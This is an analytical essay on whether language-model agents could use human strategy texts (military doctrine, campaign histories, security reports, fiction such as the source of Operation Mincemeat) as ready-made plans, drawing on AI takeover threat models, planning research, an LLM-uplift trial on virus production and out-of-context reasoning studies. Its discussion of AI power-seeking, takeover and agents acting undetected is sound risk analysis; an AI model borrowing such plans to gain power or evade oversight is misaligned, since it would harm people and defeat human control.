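# Human strategy texts as ready-made plans for language-model agents

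## The argument that the plans have already been written

A strategy text is any human writing that describes how to reach a goal against difficulty or opposition. Examples include military doctrine, histories of campaigns, write-ups of computer break-ins, and heist novels. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from collections of writing large enough to include much of this material.

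Some people doubt that a language model could be a dangerous agent, because they think it can't work out where an untried plan would lead. One answer is that it may not need to, because people tried many plans long ago and wrote down what happened. A model trained on those records could start from them.

### From text to agent

Developers make a language model by gathering text, splitting it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and training a neural network to predict each token from the ones before it. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, to make the right token slightly more likely next time. The trained network stores statistical patterns from the text but loses much of the detail. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare this to a JPEG, an image file that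 keeps the picture but discards some of its information.

Developers then train the model further by having human raters score its answers and adjusting its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can often do the scoring. Many recent models have also learned to write out long reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

On its own, the model only produces text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools and runs it in a loop. The model writes a command, such as one to run a search, edit a file or send a message. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input before the model writes the next one. Because the agent can adjust its plan after each result, it needs less foresight than it would if it had to get every step right in advance.

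Foresight of the demanding kind is simulation: working out, before acting, what would follow from actions not yet taken. It requires a world model, meaning whatever an agent uses, explicit or hidden in its weights, to predict the effects of actions. The computer scientist Yann LeCun gives a compact definition in a published conversation, LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*. Take the state of the world at one moment and an action you imagine taking, and the world model returns the state that would result:

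s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

Here s is the state, a is the action and f is the world model. Feeding each predicted state back into f predicts where a whole sequence of imagined actions would end. Planning is a search for a sequence whose predicted end is the desired one. An earlier outline of LeCun's ideas, Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), describes the world model as "a kind of simulator" for the part of the world relevant to the task.

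A story offers something different. Take the wooden horse at Troy. The Greeks can't get through the walls, so they leave a hollow horse full of soldiers outside and pretend to sail home. The Trojans drag it in, and at night the soldiers open the gates. In the notation above this is one finished path, from a starting state through a handful of actions to an end state. It isn't f, and it can't tell you what would have happened if the Trojans had burned the horse on the beach. But a reader who needs to get something past a guarded wall now knows that the guards may carry it in themselves, and didn't have to work that out. This is borrowed foresight: knowledge of what a course of action leads to that comes from a text instead of from the agent's own reckoning. (A poet may have made the ending up, of course, in which case the foresight is only as good as the poet's guess.)

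### The sceptic's argument and the reply

Set out as premises, the doubt about language models runs like this:

1. A plan that would let an AI system do great harm against human resistance would be unprecedented.
2. To foresee where an unprecedented plan leads, a planner has to simulate it.
3. Language models do not simulate.
4. Therefore language models are not dangerous planners.

Few people assert all four lines together, but pieces of the reasoning turn up in print. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, joked that if GPT-4 ever went rogue, people could stymie it by throwing a simple planning problem at it. He had just watched the model fail such problems once his group gave the actions unfamiliar names. A post on the forum LessWrong, *These are my reasons to worry less about loss of control*, comes closer to premise 1. Its author expects agents built on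 language models to top out at about the level of a smart human, and so thinks we can probably rule out takeover stories in which an AI invents new science, such as nanobots, that gives it a decisive advantage. (The author still finds it likely that such agents will do some new science.)

People who answer with human texts reject premise 1. Nanobots would be one route to power, but bribery, deception and patient infiltration are others, and many books describe how those went. If the plan has precedents, premise 2 doesn't apply. Much of the reply's appeal is that it doesn't dispute premise 3. You can grant, for the sake of argument, that language models don't simulate at all and still think that the conclusion doesn't follow.

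An unprecedented plan may still consist entirely of known parts. *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* considers AI's new results in mathematics, including a construction for the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that no human had managed despite a million-dollar prize. Ruthenis judges that these results combine known approaches and known pieces in predictable ways, and that the difficulty lay in the laborious, tricky assembly. If that judgement is right, a result can be new as a whole, and hard enough that nobody had achieved it, without containing any new parts. Mathematics is an easier case than a plan against people, because anyone can check a finished construction and there is no equivalent check for the plan. Still, the example shows that a plan's novelty is weak evidence that its parts are missing from existing texts.

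The sceptic has a better premise available, which is that even if the parts of a plan are old, their combination is new, and somebody has to foresee how they will affect one another. Old texts don't refute this, but they reduce how much is left to foresee, perhaps by a lot. The disagreement is then about how much remains.

### How much of planning is retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, distinguishes more carefully than most between what language models borrow from existing text and what remains to be done. In his view, the models do "universal approximate retrieval". They rebuild an answer word by word from patterns in their training text, so they aren't guaranteed to reproduce even a memorized answer exactly. They also mix sources freely, which makes them good at proposing ideas. Kambhampati splits planning into two jobs. The first is knowing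 which actions exist, what each requires and brings about, and what standard recipes and past plans are available. The second is assembling that knowledge into an executable plan that handles all the interactions between subgoals. For example, painting a ceiling and painting a ladder are both easy, but someone who needs the ladder to reach the ceiling has to paint the ceiling first or wait for the ladder to dry.

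He thinks language models are often good at supplying the knowledge, but he found no sign that they could do the assembling on their own. His evidence came from models up to the GPT-4 generation, which newer systems have replaced, so it doesn't show what agents do now. Neither his distinction nor an exception he allows depends on those results. The exception is that the assembling is sometimes unnecessary, because the model has already seen a case that closely matches the problem. The argument that human texts already contain the plans relies on the same idea. It is unclear how often an agent with a real goal meets a problem that a text matches so closely.

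LeCun would expect the answer to be "not often enough". He says in LeCun and Manyika that people use a mental model of the world to plan in situations they have never faced, whereas a language model needs training for every situation it may encounter. Since there are infinitely many questions, he argues, an unusual one that the training missed will always turn up, and then "you get nonsense". In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble reports LeCun's view that real reasoning is internal simulation and that a chain of thought is a very inefficient way of forcing a text predictor to approximate it.

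LeCun also doubts that writing holds enough information. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he is asked whether one could construct a world model from language alone. He answers that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, possibly a simulated one, because an environment is much richer than anything language can express. This directly challenges the idea that an agent can borrow foresight from written plans, because if most of what made a plan work was never written down, a reader gets little more than the outline.

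One of LeCun's illustrations suggests that the outline can be useful. Meta AI's account describes a teenager who has never driven on snow but knows that it is slippery and that driving too aggressively could end in a skid. LeCun attributes this knowledge to common sense, which he considers a collection of models of the world. That may be right, but many teenagers know it because a parent or a driving manual told them, and it serves them just as well, though no manual can tell them how hard to brake on a particular hill.

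LeCun makes a concession that matters even more for premise 3. He says a "pure LLM" (large language model) does no search, but he grants that some newer systems produce many candidate answers and use a separate network to rate them and pick the best, which he regards as a very primitive form of search. "Language models do not simulate" could therefore be true of the bare model but misleading about an agent built around it. There is also a mathematical argument that any agent good enough at a wide range of long tasks must contain a world model, whether or not its makers put one there.

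Farrell and colleagues, including the psychologist Alison Gopnik, think the word "agent" is misleading. Intelligent agents perceive a changing world and act on it, build new models of it, revise those models on new evidence and come up with new goals. Current systems, they say, are very far from these human capacities. They class large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, as technologies that let people use what other people have found out. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants. Shalizi (2025), one of the co-authors, calls language models "a new form of information retrieval" rather than minds.

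They offer this as a reason to stop worrying about superintelligent agents and attend to society instead. Yet their description fits the reply from texts rather well. If a model can put a user in touch with thousands of job applicants, it can do the same with thousands of generals, fraudsters and burglars, and the user can supply the goal. They also give the main reason for caution, which is that such models tend to be least accurate in situations that are entirely new or were rare in the training data. *AI as Social Technology*, a later essay that builds on the article, traces this to training for good average performance, which improves accuracy in common cases at the expense of rare ones. It adds that a model may give no sign that a situation is unfamiliar. Famous stratagems are common in print, but the situation in which an agent would have to use one may be very rare, and the agent might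 not notice that it is.

The arguments so far concern retrieval, but Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures*, an essay on how an AI takeover might come about, starts with a model that can plan. A fictional company, Magma, trains a model called Alex, first to predict what comes next in many kinds of data, then to imitate what a human at a computer would do, and then by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) on a wide range of hard tasks. Alex becomes a "generally competent creative planner" that can handle situations unlike those in its training. Cotra argues that reaching very high accuracy on many kinds of text at once pushes a model towards deeper principles, such as how cause and effect work, which carry over to new situations. Crude statistics are enough for passable results on many kinds of text, and memorizing is enough to do well on one narrow kind, but for high accuracy across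 many kinds, crude statistics are inadequate and memorizing is intractable.

Cotra assumes, as a premise of her scenario, that Alex becomes competent and creative, and she says she won't defend the assumption that the training method scales that far. Citing Alex against the sceptic would therefore beg the question, since she assumes that premise 3 is false of the machines she describes. Showing that written plans are useless to today's agents would not weaken her argument either, because Alex could plan without them and would use strategy texts such as Clausewitz's only for convenience.

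In an online discussion of what a takeover attempt by fairly weak AI systems would involve, one participant said that actual agents had not looked much like Alex. Someone had suggested that such systems might pursue a thousand plans at once because they have far more working memory than people. The participant replied that this assumes planning takes little effort, when language-model agents are particularly weak at medium-term planning and at recovering when plans go wrong. The first agents able to do serious harm might therefore be unusually bad planners that plan less than a human would. This is an impression, not a measurement, and impressions of AI systems go out of date quickly. If it is correct, it both supports and weakens the argument about ready-made plans, because a bad planner has good reason to borrow a plan but will be no better at rescuing a borrowed plan than one of its own.

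### Three versions of the reply

People who say that the plans have already been written could mean at least three things, and different evidence would support each.

On the strong version of the argument, texts replace simulation because the agent already knows from them how such plans turn out and needs no other foresight. Supporting this would require an agent that succeeds on its first attempt in a setting new to it, without testing anything beforehand. That success would not be enough, because an agent that adapts an old plan successfully may have been simulating the outcome in its weights. A defender of the strong version would also have to show that the same agent is bad at predicting the outcomes of comparable plans that no text describes.

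The moderate version of the argument is that texts shorten the search for a plan, but the agent must still check what it finds. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes one way this could work. A language model suggests a plan based on what it has read, a bank of outside critics tests it, and the model uses their criticisms to try again until they accept a plan. If the moderate version is right, agents with a relevant text should reach their goals more often or in fewer tries, and should lose much of that gain when experimenters take away their means of checking. An agent can easily check a plan that is a piece of code by running it in private, but if it can test a lie only by telling it to the guard, it risks being caught.

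The sceptical version is that strategy texts mainly teach a model to write plausible plans. Kambhampati points to travel guidebooks, mostly extracted from language models, that disappointed buyers who had mistaken them for usable plans. Evidence for this version would be that human judges rate the plans highly, that the plans fail when somebody carries them out, and that more exposure to strategy texts raises the ratings but not the success rate. Any of the three versions might be true for some kinds of task and false for others.

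### Where a borrowed plan can fail

An agent can know a plan and still fail to carry it out. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* describes what an AI would need to seek power successfully, including enough knowledge of the world to recognize the available paths to power. It also notes how often people fail to act on their plans, as when someone resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't go.

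A borrowed plan can fail at any of five steps: the record, recall, adaptation, execution and revision. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole plan would succeed about 59% of the time. The steps aren't really independent, since good revision can make up for poor execution, but the calculation shows roughly how quickly small weaknesses add up.

Suppose an agent wants to get a program past a company's defences, and the best precedent is the Trojan horse. The story has to include the details the plan needs, but it contains almost nothing about how to build a convincing horse. The agent may not recall the story, because its problem mentions mail filters and passwords and nothing that points to Troy. To adapt the story, it has to find an equivalent of the gift, something the company's staff will want to bring inside. People have already done this, which is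 why such programs are called Trojans. To execute the plan, the agent has to complete every step in order without losing track. When the staff grow suspicious and start to inspect the gift, the agent has to revise the plan, and the story doesn't cover that situation.

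## What strategy texts record and what they leave out

The first step at which a borrowed plan can fail is the written record, because an agent can't recall what nobody wrote down. How much a text records depends a good deal on who wrote it and how they got their knowledge.

| Kind of text | Whose foresight or experience | In what form | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Generations of officers | General methods and principles | The particular case |
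| History | People who took part, as later writers reconstruct it | One course of events with a known ending | What else could have happened, and agreement on causes |
| Security writing | Someone who tested or investigated a real system | Exact steps for a named system | Other systems, and the same system after repair |
| Fiction | The author's imagination | A complete plot | Any test against the world |

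### Doctrine

Doctrine is the body of methods that an armed force teaches its officers, partly so that people who have never met can plan together. A planning manual explains how a staff gets from a mission to several courses of action (candidate plans put before a commander), how to compare them, and which questions about supply or timing people tend to forget. Its writers have drawn on many operations and removed the names, dates and places, which makes the manual reusable but means that a commander can't learn from it whether to cross a particular river on a particular night.

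NATO's standard definition calls military doctrine "authoritative" but adds that it "requires judgement in application". The US Joint Chiefs of Staff have gone further since January 2019, describing joint doctrine, which all the US services share, as "official advice" and adding that "the judgment of the commander is paramount in all situations". Earlier US publications required commanders to follow joint doctrine unless exceptional circumstances dictated otherwise.

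In the 1820s, the Prussian general Clausewitz explained in *On War* why military theory can't provide rules as firm as those for building a fortress. Earlier writers had wanted such rules. One school reduced victory to bringing superior numbers to the right place at the right time. Another writer started from the sensible idea that an army needs a base, replaced the base with its length, then the length with the angle between the base and the army, and ended up with geometry that Clausewitz thought useless. He objected that all of them calculated with fixed quantities when everything in war varies, looked only at material things, and considered only one side, although the enemy is acting too.

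Fear, courage and hatred make it hard to form a theory of war, and so does bad information, which leaves commanders planning in what Clausewitz calls "a mere twilight". But the enemy's reaction is the most important difficulty for a borrowed plan. A theory has to deal with classes of events, while a particular enemy's response to a particular move is an individual case, which Clausewitz says must always be left to judgement and talent.

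Clausewitz still thought books were useful. He says theory exists so that each new person can build on what others have worked out instead of starting again. It should educate the future commander's mind but not accompany him to the battlefield, just as a sensible tutor doesn't lead a pupil by the hand for life. Any benefit from studying appears later, in the decisions the commander makes when he has no rule to consult.

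Clausewitz also thought the problem was less severe for junior officers, who have fewer ends and means to weigh and can see most of what matters to them. He thought rules work better for conducting a battle than for deciding what to do with the victory, because conducting a battle depends more on physical things. By the same reasoning, an agent should get the most from a manual when its obstacle is technical, and the least when its plan depends on how other people will react. In both cases the agent must supply the judgement that the manual's writers expected from an officer, so anyone who asks a language model to plan from doctrine is assuming that it can.

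### History

A history supplies the particular case that doctrine leaves out, showing a plan that someone tried and how it turned out. But the historian already knew the outcome when writing. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, told different groups that it had ended in different ways, and asked how likely each ending had been. People tended to rate the ending they had heard as the likelier one all along, and didn't notice that hearing it had influenced them. A planner who borrows from history wants to know how often such a plan works, and a gripping account of one success is a poor guide to that.

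Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the German General Staff from 1891 to the end of 1905, is the classic case of a general with a favourite precedent, the battle of Cannae. There, in southern Italy, Hannibal's Carthaginian army destroyed a larger Roman one in 216 BC. In the usual reconstruction, Hannibal pushed his centre forward and let the Romans drive it back. As they followed it, his African infantry on either side turned inwards and attacked their flanks. His cavalry, having chased off the Roman horsemen, came round to close the rear. The Carthaginians then killed tens of thousands of men packed too tightly to fight.

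After he retired, Schlieffen wrote a series of studies titled *Cannae*, which began to appear in 1909. In them he compared the battles of Frederick the Great, Napoleon and the elder Moltke (who led the Prussian staff against Austria and France) with Hannibal's victory at Cannae. He argued that the conditions for annihilating an army had not changed in two thousand years, although weapons had changed completely, and that the attacker should aim at the flanks and rear rather than the front.

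The Schlieffen Plan comes from a December 1905 memorandum about a war against France. Most of the German army was to wheel through the Netherlands and Belgium into northern France, with the outermost troops passing west of Paris. It would then press the French from behind against their frontier fortresses and the Swiss border.

Cannae gives a planner very little help with this. Hannibal fought for a day on a field he could ride across. Schlieffen's right wing would have to march for weeks, far from its railheads, while the French could move troops by rail inside the ring he was trying to close. Hannibal also closed in from both sides, whereas the memorandum relies on one very strong wing. Frederick's attack on a single flank at Leuthen in 1757 is a nearer match. Schlieffen saw some of the difficulty himself, writing that a perfect Cannae needs a Hannibal on one side and a Terentius Varro,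 the losing Roman consul, on the other, both cooperating towards the same result. A planner who borrows the precedent can't arrange for the enemy to have a Varro in command. Rome refused to make peace after Cannae and won the war fifteen years later, when Carthage surrendered.

In August 1914 the younger Moltke, nephew of the elder and Schlieffen's successor, sent his main force through Belgium but not the Netherlands. Its right wing turned in east of Paris instead of going around the city, the French shifted troops across by rail, and in September the Allies stopped the Germans at the Marne. This outcome doesn't settle whether the borrowed plan was any good, because historians disagree about what the plan was.

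German officers writing after the war said that Schlieffen had left a winning plan and that Moltke had spoiled it by weakening the right wing. Gerhard Ritter, who published the text of Schlieffen's memorandum in *The Schlieffen Plan* (1956), also took it to be Germany's war plan but judged it a reckless gamble. Terence Zuber then argued in *The Schlieffen Plan Reconsidered* (1999) that there had never been a Schlieffen plan. The memorandum uses divisions that Germany did not have, and Zuber reads it as an argument for a bigger army. He says that Schlieffen really intended to counter-attack much nearer the frontier, and that the officers invented the master plan afterwards to blame Moltke, who had died in 1916. Terence Holmes, Robert Foley and Annika Mombauer, among others, answered that the surviving documents do show a great offensive through Belgium, even if there was no single fixed timetable.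 Allied bombing destroyed much of the German army's archive in 1945, so historians cannot settle the question simply by checking the records.

The literature a model is trained on includes three accounts of the Schlieffen Plan: it was brilliant but a timid successor ruined it, it was bad and deserved to fail, or it never existed. These accounts largely agree on where the armies went but disagree about why the attack failed. Anyone reusing the plan needs to know why, because the reason determines which parts they can safely change. It isn't even certain that Schlieffen based his plan on Cannae. He published his studies of the battle several years after the memorandum, and he may have used Hannibal partly to argue for something he already believed.

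### Security writing

Of the four kinds, security writing comes closest to tested instructions. It includes reports of flaws in particular programs, accounts by testers who broke into a client's network with permission, and investigations of real intrusions. Someone who reports a flaw normally names the product and version, states the conditions under which the flaw appears, and gives enough detail for the maker's engineers to reproduce it. Because the writer has tried the steps and other people have repeated them, such a report is a better guide to what will happen than a general's memoirs or a novel.

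The price of so much precision is a narrow range. A step that works on one version of a program may do nothing at all on the next. Researchers commonly tell the maker in private and then wait, often for about 90 days, before they publish, so that a repair may well exist by the time anyone else reads the report. A repair only protects those who install it, though, and many organisations take months over it or never get round to it. Old reports therefore keep some value against neglected systems. The report can't tell an agent whether its own target is one of them. (The agent can often find out by looking, which is more than Schlieffen could do with the French.)

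These texts also tend to leave out most of the failed approaches. An author may have spent weeks on them, but the account runs straight from the first clue to the result. Some authors also hold back details on purpose. Investigators, by contrast, can't report what an intruder considered and dropped, because they work backwards from the traces the intruder left. A report on one flaw in one program also seldom covers a real organisation's other defences, such as staff who notice odd traffic.

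Security specialists also publish catalogues of the types of mistake that programmers keep making. These go out of date much more slowly than reports on single flaws, but they share doctrine's weakness, because the reader still has to find the mistake in the system at hand. Researchers can measure how much either kind of text adds to an agent's success, because a test on software usually ends in a clear pass or fail.

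### Fiction

One of the most celebrated deceptions of the Second World War reportedly came from a detective story, even though fiction seems a poor place to look for plans. In a novel the author decides what works, so a guard can fall asleep because the author needs him to. A plan in a novel may convince thousands of readers, but that only shows it sounds plausible to people who aren't guarding anything.

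In the spring of 1943 the Allies were preparing to invade Sicily and wanted the Germans to expect them in Greece and Sardinia. In Operation Mincemeat, British intelligence officers dressed a corpse as a British officer, attached a briefcase with misleading letters, and had a submarine release it off the coast of Spain. Spain was officially neutral, but many of its officials favoured Germany, so the planners hoped the letters would reach Berlin, and they did.

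In *Operation Mincemeat*, Macintyre traces the idea for the operation to a memorandum of 29 September 1939, issued under the name of Admiral John Godfrey, the director of naval intelligence. Macintyre thinks it has all the marks of Godfrey's assistant Ian Fleming, who later created James Bond. It is usually called the Trout memo because it compared deceiving an enemy to fishing for trout. The twenty-eighth of its fifty-one suggestions was to dress a corpse as an airman, put despatches in its pockets, and drop it on the coast as if its parachute had failed. The memo credits this idea to a book by Basil Thomson, a former head of criminal investigation at Scotland Yard who also wrote detective novels.

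Macintyre identifies the book as *The Milliner's Hat Mystery*, from 1937. In his summary, it opens with a dead man in a barn, and the detective works out that every document in the man's pockets is forged. The summary doesn't mention an airman, a parachute, a coast or an enemy waiting to read the despatches. If the summary is fair, whoever wrote number 28 had already changed the story a great deal, or had misremembered it in a useful way. The novel supplied the idea that a dead body can make false papers seem genuine.

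The other suggestions included footballs coated in luminous paint to attract submarines, a fake treasure ship full of commandos, and forged copies of *The Times*. According to Macintyre, none of these came to anything. Anyone who cites Mincemeat as evidence that novels contain usable plans should also count the suggestions that failed.

Number 28 then went unused for about three years. In September 1942 an aircraft on its way to Gibraltar crashed off Cádiz, and the body of a British courier washed ashore in Spain with a letter in his pocket that gave the date of the coming invasion of North Africa. The Spanish returned the body. Investigators found sand still in the buttonholes of his coat and concluded that nobody had unbuttoned it. The Germans did get a copy of a notebook belonging to a French officer killed in the same crash. The accident showed the British, as no novelist could have,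 that papers from a wreck off that coast could reach German hands but might not.

The National WWII Museum's *Secret Agents, Secret Armies* describes how Charles Cholmondeley, an air force officer working for the security service MI5, proposed a version of the scheme about a month after the crash. He called it Trojan Horse. The committee in charge of double agents turned it down, but its chairman, another detective novelist, assigned the naval officer and barrister Ewen Montagu to work on it with Cholmondeley.

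Montagu and Cholmondeley then had to find out most of what they needed. According to the Trout memo, corpses were easy to obtain from the Naval Hospital. But a London coroner told Montagu that every body has to be accounted for, even in wartime, and a suitable one did not turn up until late January 1943. It was the body of Glyndwr Michael, a homeless Welshman who had died after eating rat poison. The memo also said that the corpse would have to be fresh, but this one spent almost three months in storage. Cholmondeley's draft called for filling the lungs with water and dropping the body from an aircraft. A leading pathologist explained that the water was unnecessary because people who crash at sea often die of shock. The aircraft was replaced by a submarine. The navy's hydrographer advised on tides and currents. They chose the port of Huelva because it had an active German agent, friendly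 relations between the Germans and local officers, and a British vice-consul they could trust. They also hoped that its coroner would be less sophisticated than a big-city doctor.

The planners had to invent other details. They made the dead man Major William Martin of the Royal Marines, in part because a naval officer would have needed a made-to-measure uniform and nobody wanted to bring a tailor to the mortuary. They gave him a fiancée, a receipt for her ring, used theatre tickets and an overdraft. The most important letter was supposed to be a private note from General Archibald Nye to another general. Several drafts sounded unnatural, so the planners eventually asked Nye to write it himself, and he did it very well.

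They also put a single eyelash inside the letter to check whether the trick had worked. When the Spanish returned the papers, it was gone, and the paper's fibres showed that someone had folded the letter more than once. On 14 May British codebreakers read a German message warning of an invasion in the Balkans. Before that, much had depended on people in Spain. The vice-consul got the Spanish doctors to cut the autopsy short by mentioning the heat and the smell, and the Spanish navy kept the briefcase for days while local German agents tried and failed to get it.

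After Operation Mincemeat, Hitler moved an armoured division from France to Greece and reinforced Sardinia. The official historian Michael Howard, quoted by the National WWII Museum, called Mincemeat perhaps the most successful single deception of the war. But it was part of a larger scheme that included an imaginary army in Egypt, and Hitler was already worried about the Balkans, so nobody knows how many of those troops would have moved without Mincemeat.

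This gives modest support to the argument about ready-made plans. The novel contributed about a sentence, and the planners might have managed without it, since British officers had already planted false papers on the enemy in the First World War. The sentence narrowed the search, and the planners did the rest by asking experts, running tests and watching for results, as the moderate version of the argument would predict. An agent that borrowed the same sentence would need its own way to do those things.

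Montagu's book about the operation, *The Man Who Never Was* (1953), became a strategy text itself and was for decades the standard account. Macintyre says that the government wanted the book written to conceal certain facts, and that parts of it are deliberately misleading. Its readers were learning deception from a professional who had official reasons to leave things out, and any future opponent could read it too.

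### Skill that never reaches the page

Montagu left things out deliberately. More often, writers leave something out because they don't think to mention it or don't realize they know it. This is tacit knowledge, skill that people use but have not written down or cannot put into words.

The best-known study of what texts leave out is *The TEA Set* (1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new type of gas laser, the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser, and Collins visited other laboratories that were trying to build one. He reported that none had got one to work from published articles alone. Those that succeeded had been in touch with people who already had a working laser, by visiting or telephoning them, or by hiring someone who had built one. Help from a go-between who had never built one was not enough. The people trying were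 trained physicists reading papers by other physicists, so a lack of background can't explain why the articles fell short.

The length of an electrical lead in the laser turned out to matter. Someone copying a working laser could make the lead short because it was short on the original, without realising that it had to be. Early on, someone writing an article about the laser might not have realised it either, in which case even a candid article would have left it out.

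The political scientist Michael Kenney made a similar case about Islamist militants in *Beyond the Internet* (2010). He uses the Greek words *techne* for technical knowledge that fits in a manual and *mētis* for the practical cunning that comes from doing a thing repeatedly under real conditions. He argues that online manuals teach *techne* but very little *mētis*. Militants who relied on them without training or practice tended to make basic mistakes, so their devices failed and police noticed their preparations. This evidence is skewed towards failures, because the authorities learn most about the people they catch. Lack of practice also makes success less likely but not impossible. US prosecutors said that the brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013 had used instructions from an online magazine.

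Collins and Kenney observed people who had chosen their own methods, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the text from the effects of other differences between them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial. It gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with language models blocked, and the other 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Everyone faced five tasks that together imitate producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

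The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The models may still have helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and the model group finished about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model group reached the step. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks, and their estimate suggests that a model multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (some harm) to 2.62. The trial was too small to support a firmer conclusion. Hong and colleagues had planned for success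 rates of about 19% and 40% on the core tasks, but the actual rates were so low that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Tacit knowledge may explain some of the low numbers. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, and the researchers suggest that watching someone may be a better way than reading to learn how to keep cells sterile or judge by eye whether they are healthy. But the researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, and it turned out to be easier than they had thought. In the DNA task, part of the trouble was that the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice. People with models sent in their first requests for materials sooner, but their requests were right about as often as everyone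 else's.

The trial had no group that learned from an experienced biologist at the bench, so it can't show how much of the failure came from missing tacit knowledge. It also had no group without texts. Everyone could read the published biology on the internet, so the comparison measures what a model adds to the texts but can't show how much the texts themselves help. The overall result may be more interesting for borrowed plans. Of the 153 people with access to those texts, 144 didn't complete the core tasks (a few dozen hadn't attended enough sessions to count as having completed the study).

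Unlike these novices, a software agent whose whole task is on a computer needs no manual skill, and it can often try again within seconds, while a failed cell culture sets a novice back days. It also doesn't have to get advice from a separate system by asking the right question, a difficulty the researchers suspect held their participants back (40% of those with models never uploaded a picture for a model to look at). A low completion rate in a wet laboratory is therefore no reason to expect a low one in computer intrusion or online fraud. The trial is more relevant to an agent that needs physical work done and has to talk an inexperienced helper through it. Even for that case, Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as a worst-case estimate. Newer models have replaced the ones they used, and the trial didn't test automated equipment for the handling.

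Confident wrong answers are the problem most likely to carry over from students to agents. If a model gets a sequence wrong, the result is the same whether a student or the model's own agent acts on it, unless something checks the sequence first.

Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three types in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), and the division is useful for thinking about software agents. The first is bodily skill, which an agent working on a computer doesn't need. The second is knowledge that people could write down but haven't, such as which alarms the night staff have learned to ignore. An agent may be able to discover this by looking around, if it can do so without being detected. The third is a sense of what is normal and fitting, which people acquire by living among others. Collins has argued that machines can't have this without taking part in society, but language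 models write passable letters in so many voices that text must carry more of it than one might have guessed.

Nye's letter is a fair test of what a model can learn from written records. The officers who drafted it before him knew the army well but couldn't make it sound natural. A present-day model might manage the tone if it had enough of his correspondence to read. But Nye also complained about American medals for British soldiers, the sort of thing two British generals would complain about that spring. A model could only have known to include that complaint if somebody had already written it down.

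## How a model learns plans from text and recalls them

A model trained on a text that describes a plan must retain something usable from the text and later recall the plan, which means applying it to a problem that doesn't name it. Researchers have fairly good evidence about how models learn from text, but they know much more about recall in undergraduates than in models.

### What a document leaves in the weights

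One page of training text usually changes a model's weights very slightly. Thousands of writers have retold the story of the Trojan Horse in different words, so the model trains on it many times, while an account of a break-in at one company may appear in the training text only once.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked which documents a model relies on when it works out an answer. The direct method would be to delete a document, train the model again and see how its answers change, but nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. They estimated the effect with an influence function instead:

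influence(d) = −∇g(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d, θ)

Here d is a document, θ is the trained model's weights, L measures how badly the model predicts the document, and g is the log-probability the model gives the answer under study. Reading from the right, −∇L is the direction in which training on the document pushes the weights. H holds the second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse, H⁻¹, corrects for how easily the weights move in different directions. ∇g gives the effect on the answer. A score of 1 means the document raises the answer's log-probability by 1. H is far too large to compute for a model with billions of weights, so the researchers approximated it.

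Researchers ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on two Cohere models, one with 7 billion weights and one with 35 billion. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 simple mathematics problems. They then looked for each answer among the 500 most influential documents. For the factual questions, they found it 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematics problems, they found it 7.4% of the time with the smaller model and never with the larger, although the 5 million documents contained answers to many of the arithmetic steps.

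The documents that ranked highly for mathematics often showed how to solve that kind of problem. For questions about the slope of a line, the top 100 documents included code or a formula for slopes for 16 of the smaller model's 20 questions and all 20 of the larger model's. A document that helped with one slope problem also tended to help with others that used different numbers. The models therefore seem to have learned methods for simple mathematics that they could apply to new cases, which goes beyond the approximate retrieval that Kambhampati describes.

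The 5 million documents were only a sample of the training text, so influential documents containing the answers might lie outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for arithmetic on small numbers. A bigger problem is that findings about school mathematics may not apply to how a model stores a stratagem. A stratagem that appears in many stories, with different people and places, may end up as a method, like the slope formula, while one from a single obscure memoir may be more like the year a particular library opened, which the model either remembers or doesn't.

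### Knowing a description and acting on it

Most strategy texts describe what somebody did, and an agent has to turn that description into its own actions. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested a very simple version of this in *Taken out of context*. They called the ability out-of-context reasoning because the model has to use information from its training that isn't in the prompt.

The researchers invented seven chatbots and trained existing models on descriptions of them, such as "the Pangolin chatbot answers in German." The training text contained no examples of Pangolin's answers. The researchers then gave the model a question in English, asked for Pangolin's reply, and checked whether it was in German. They didn't let the model write out any reasoning first.

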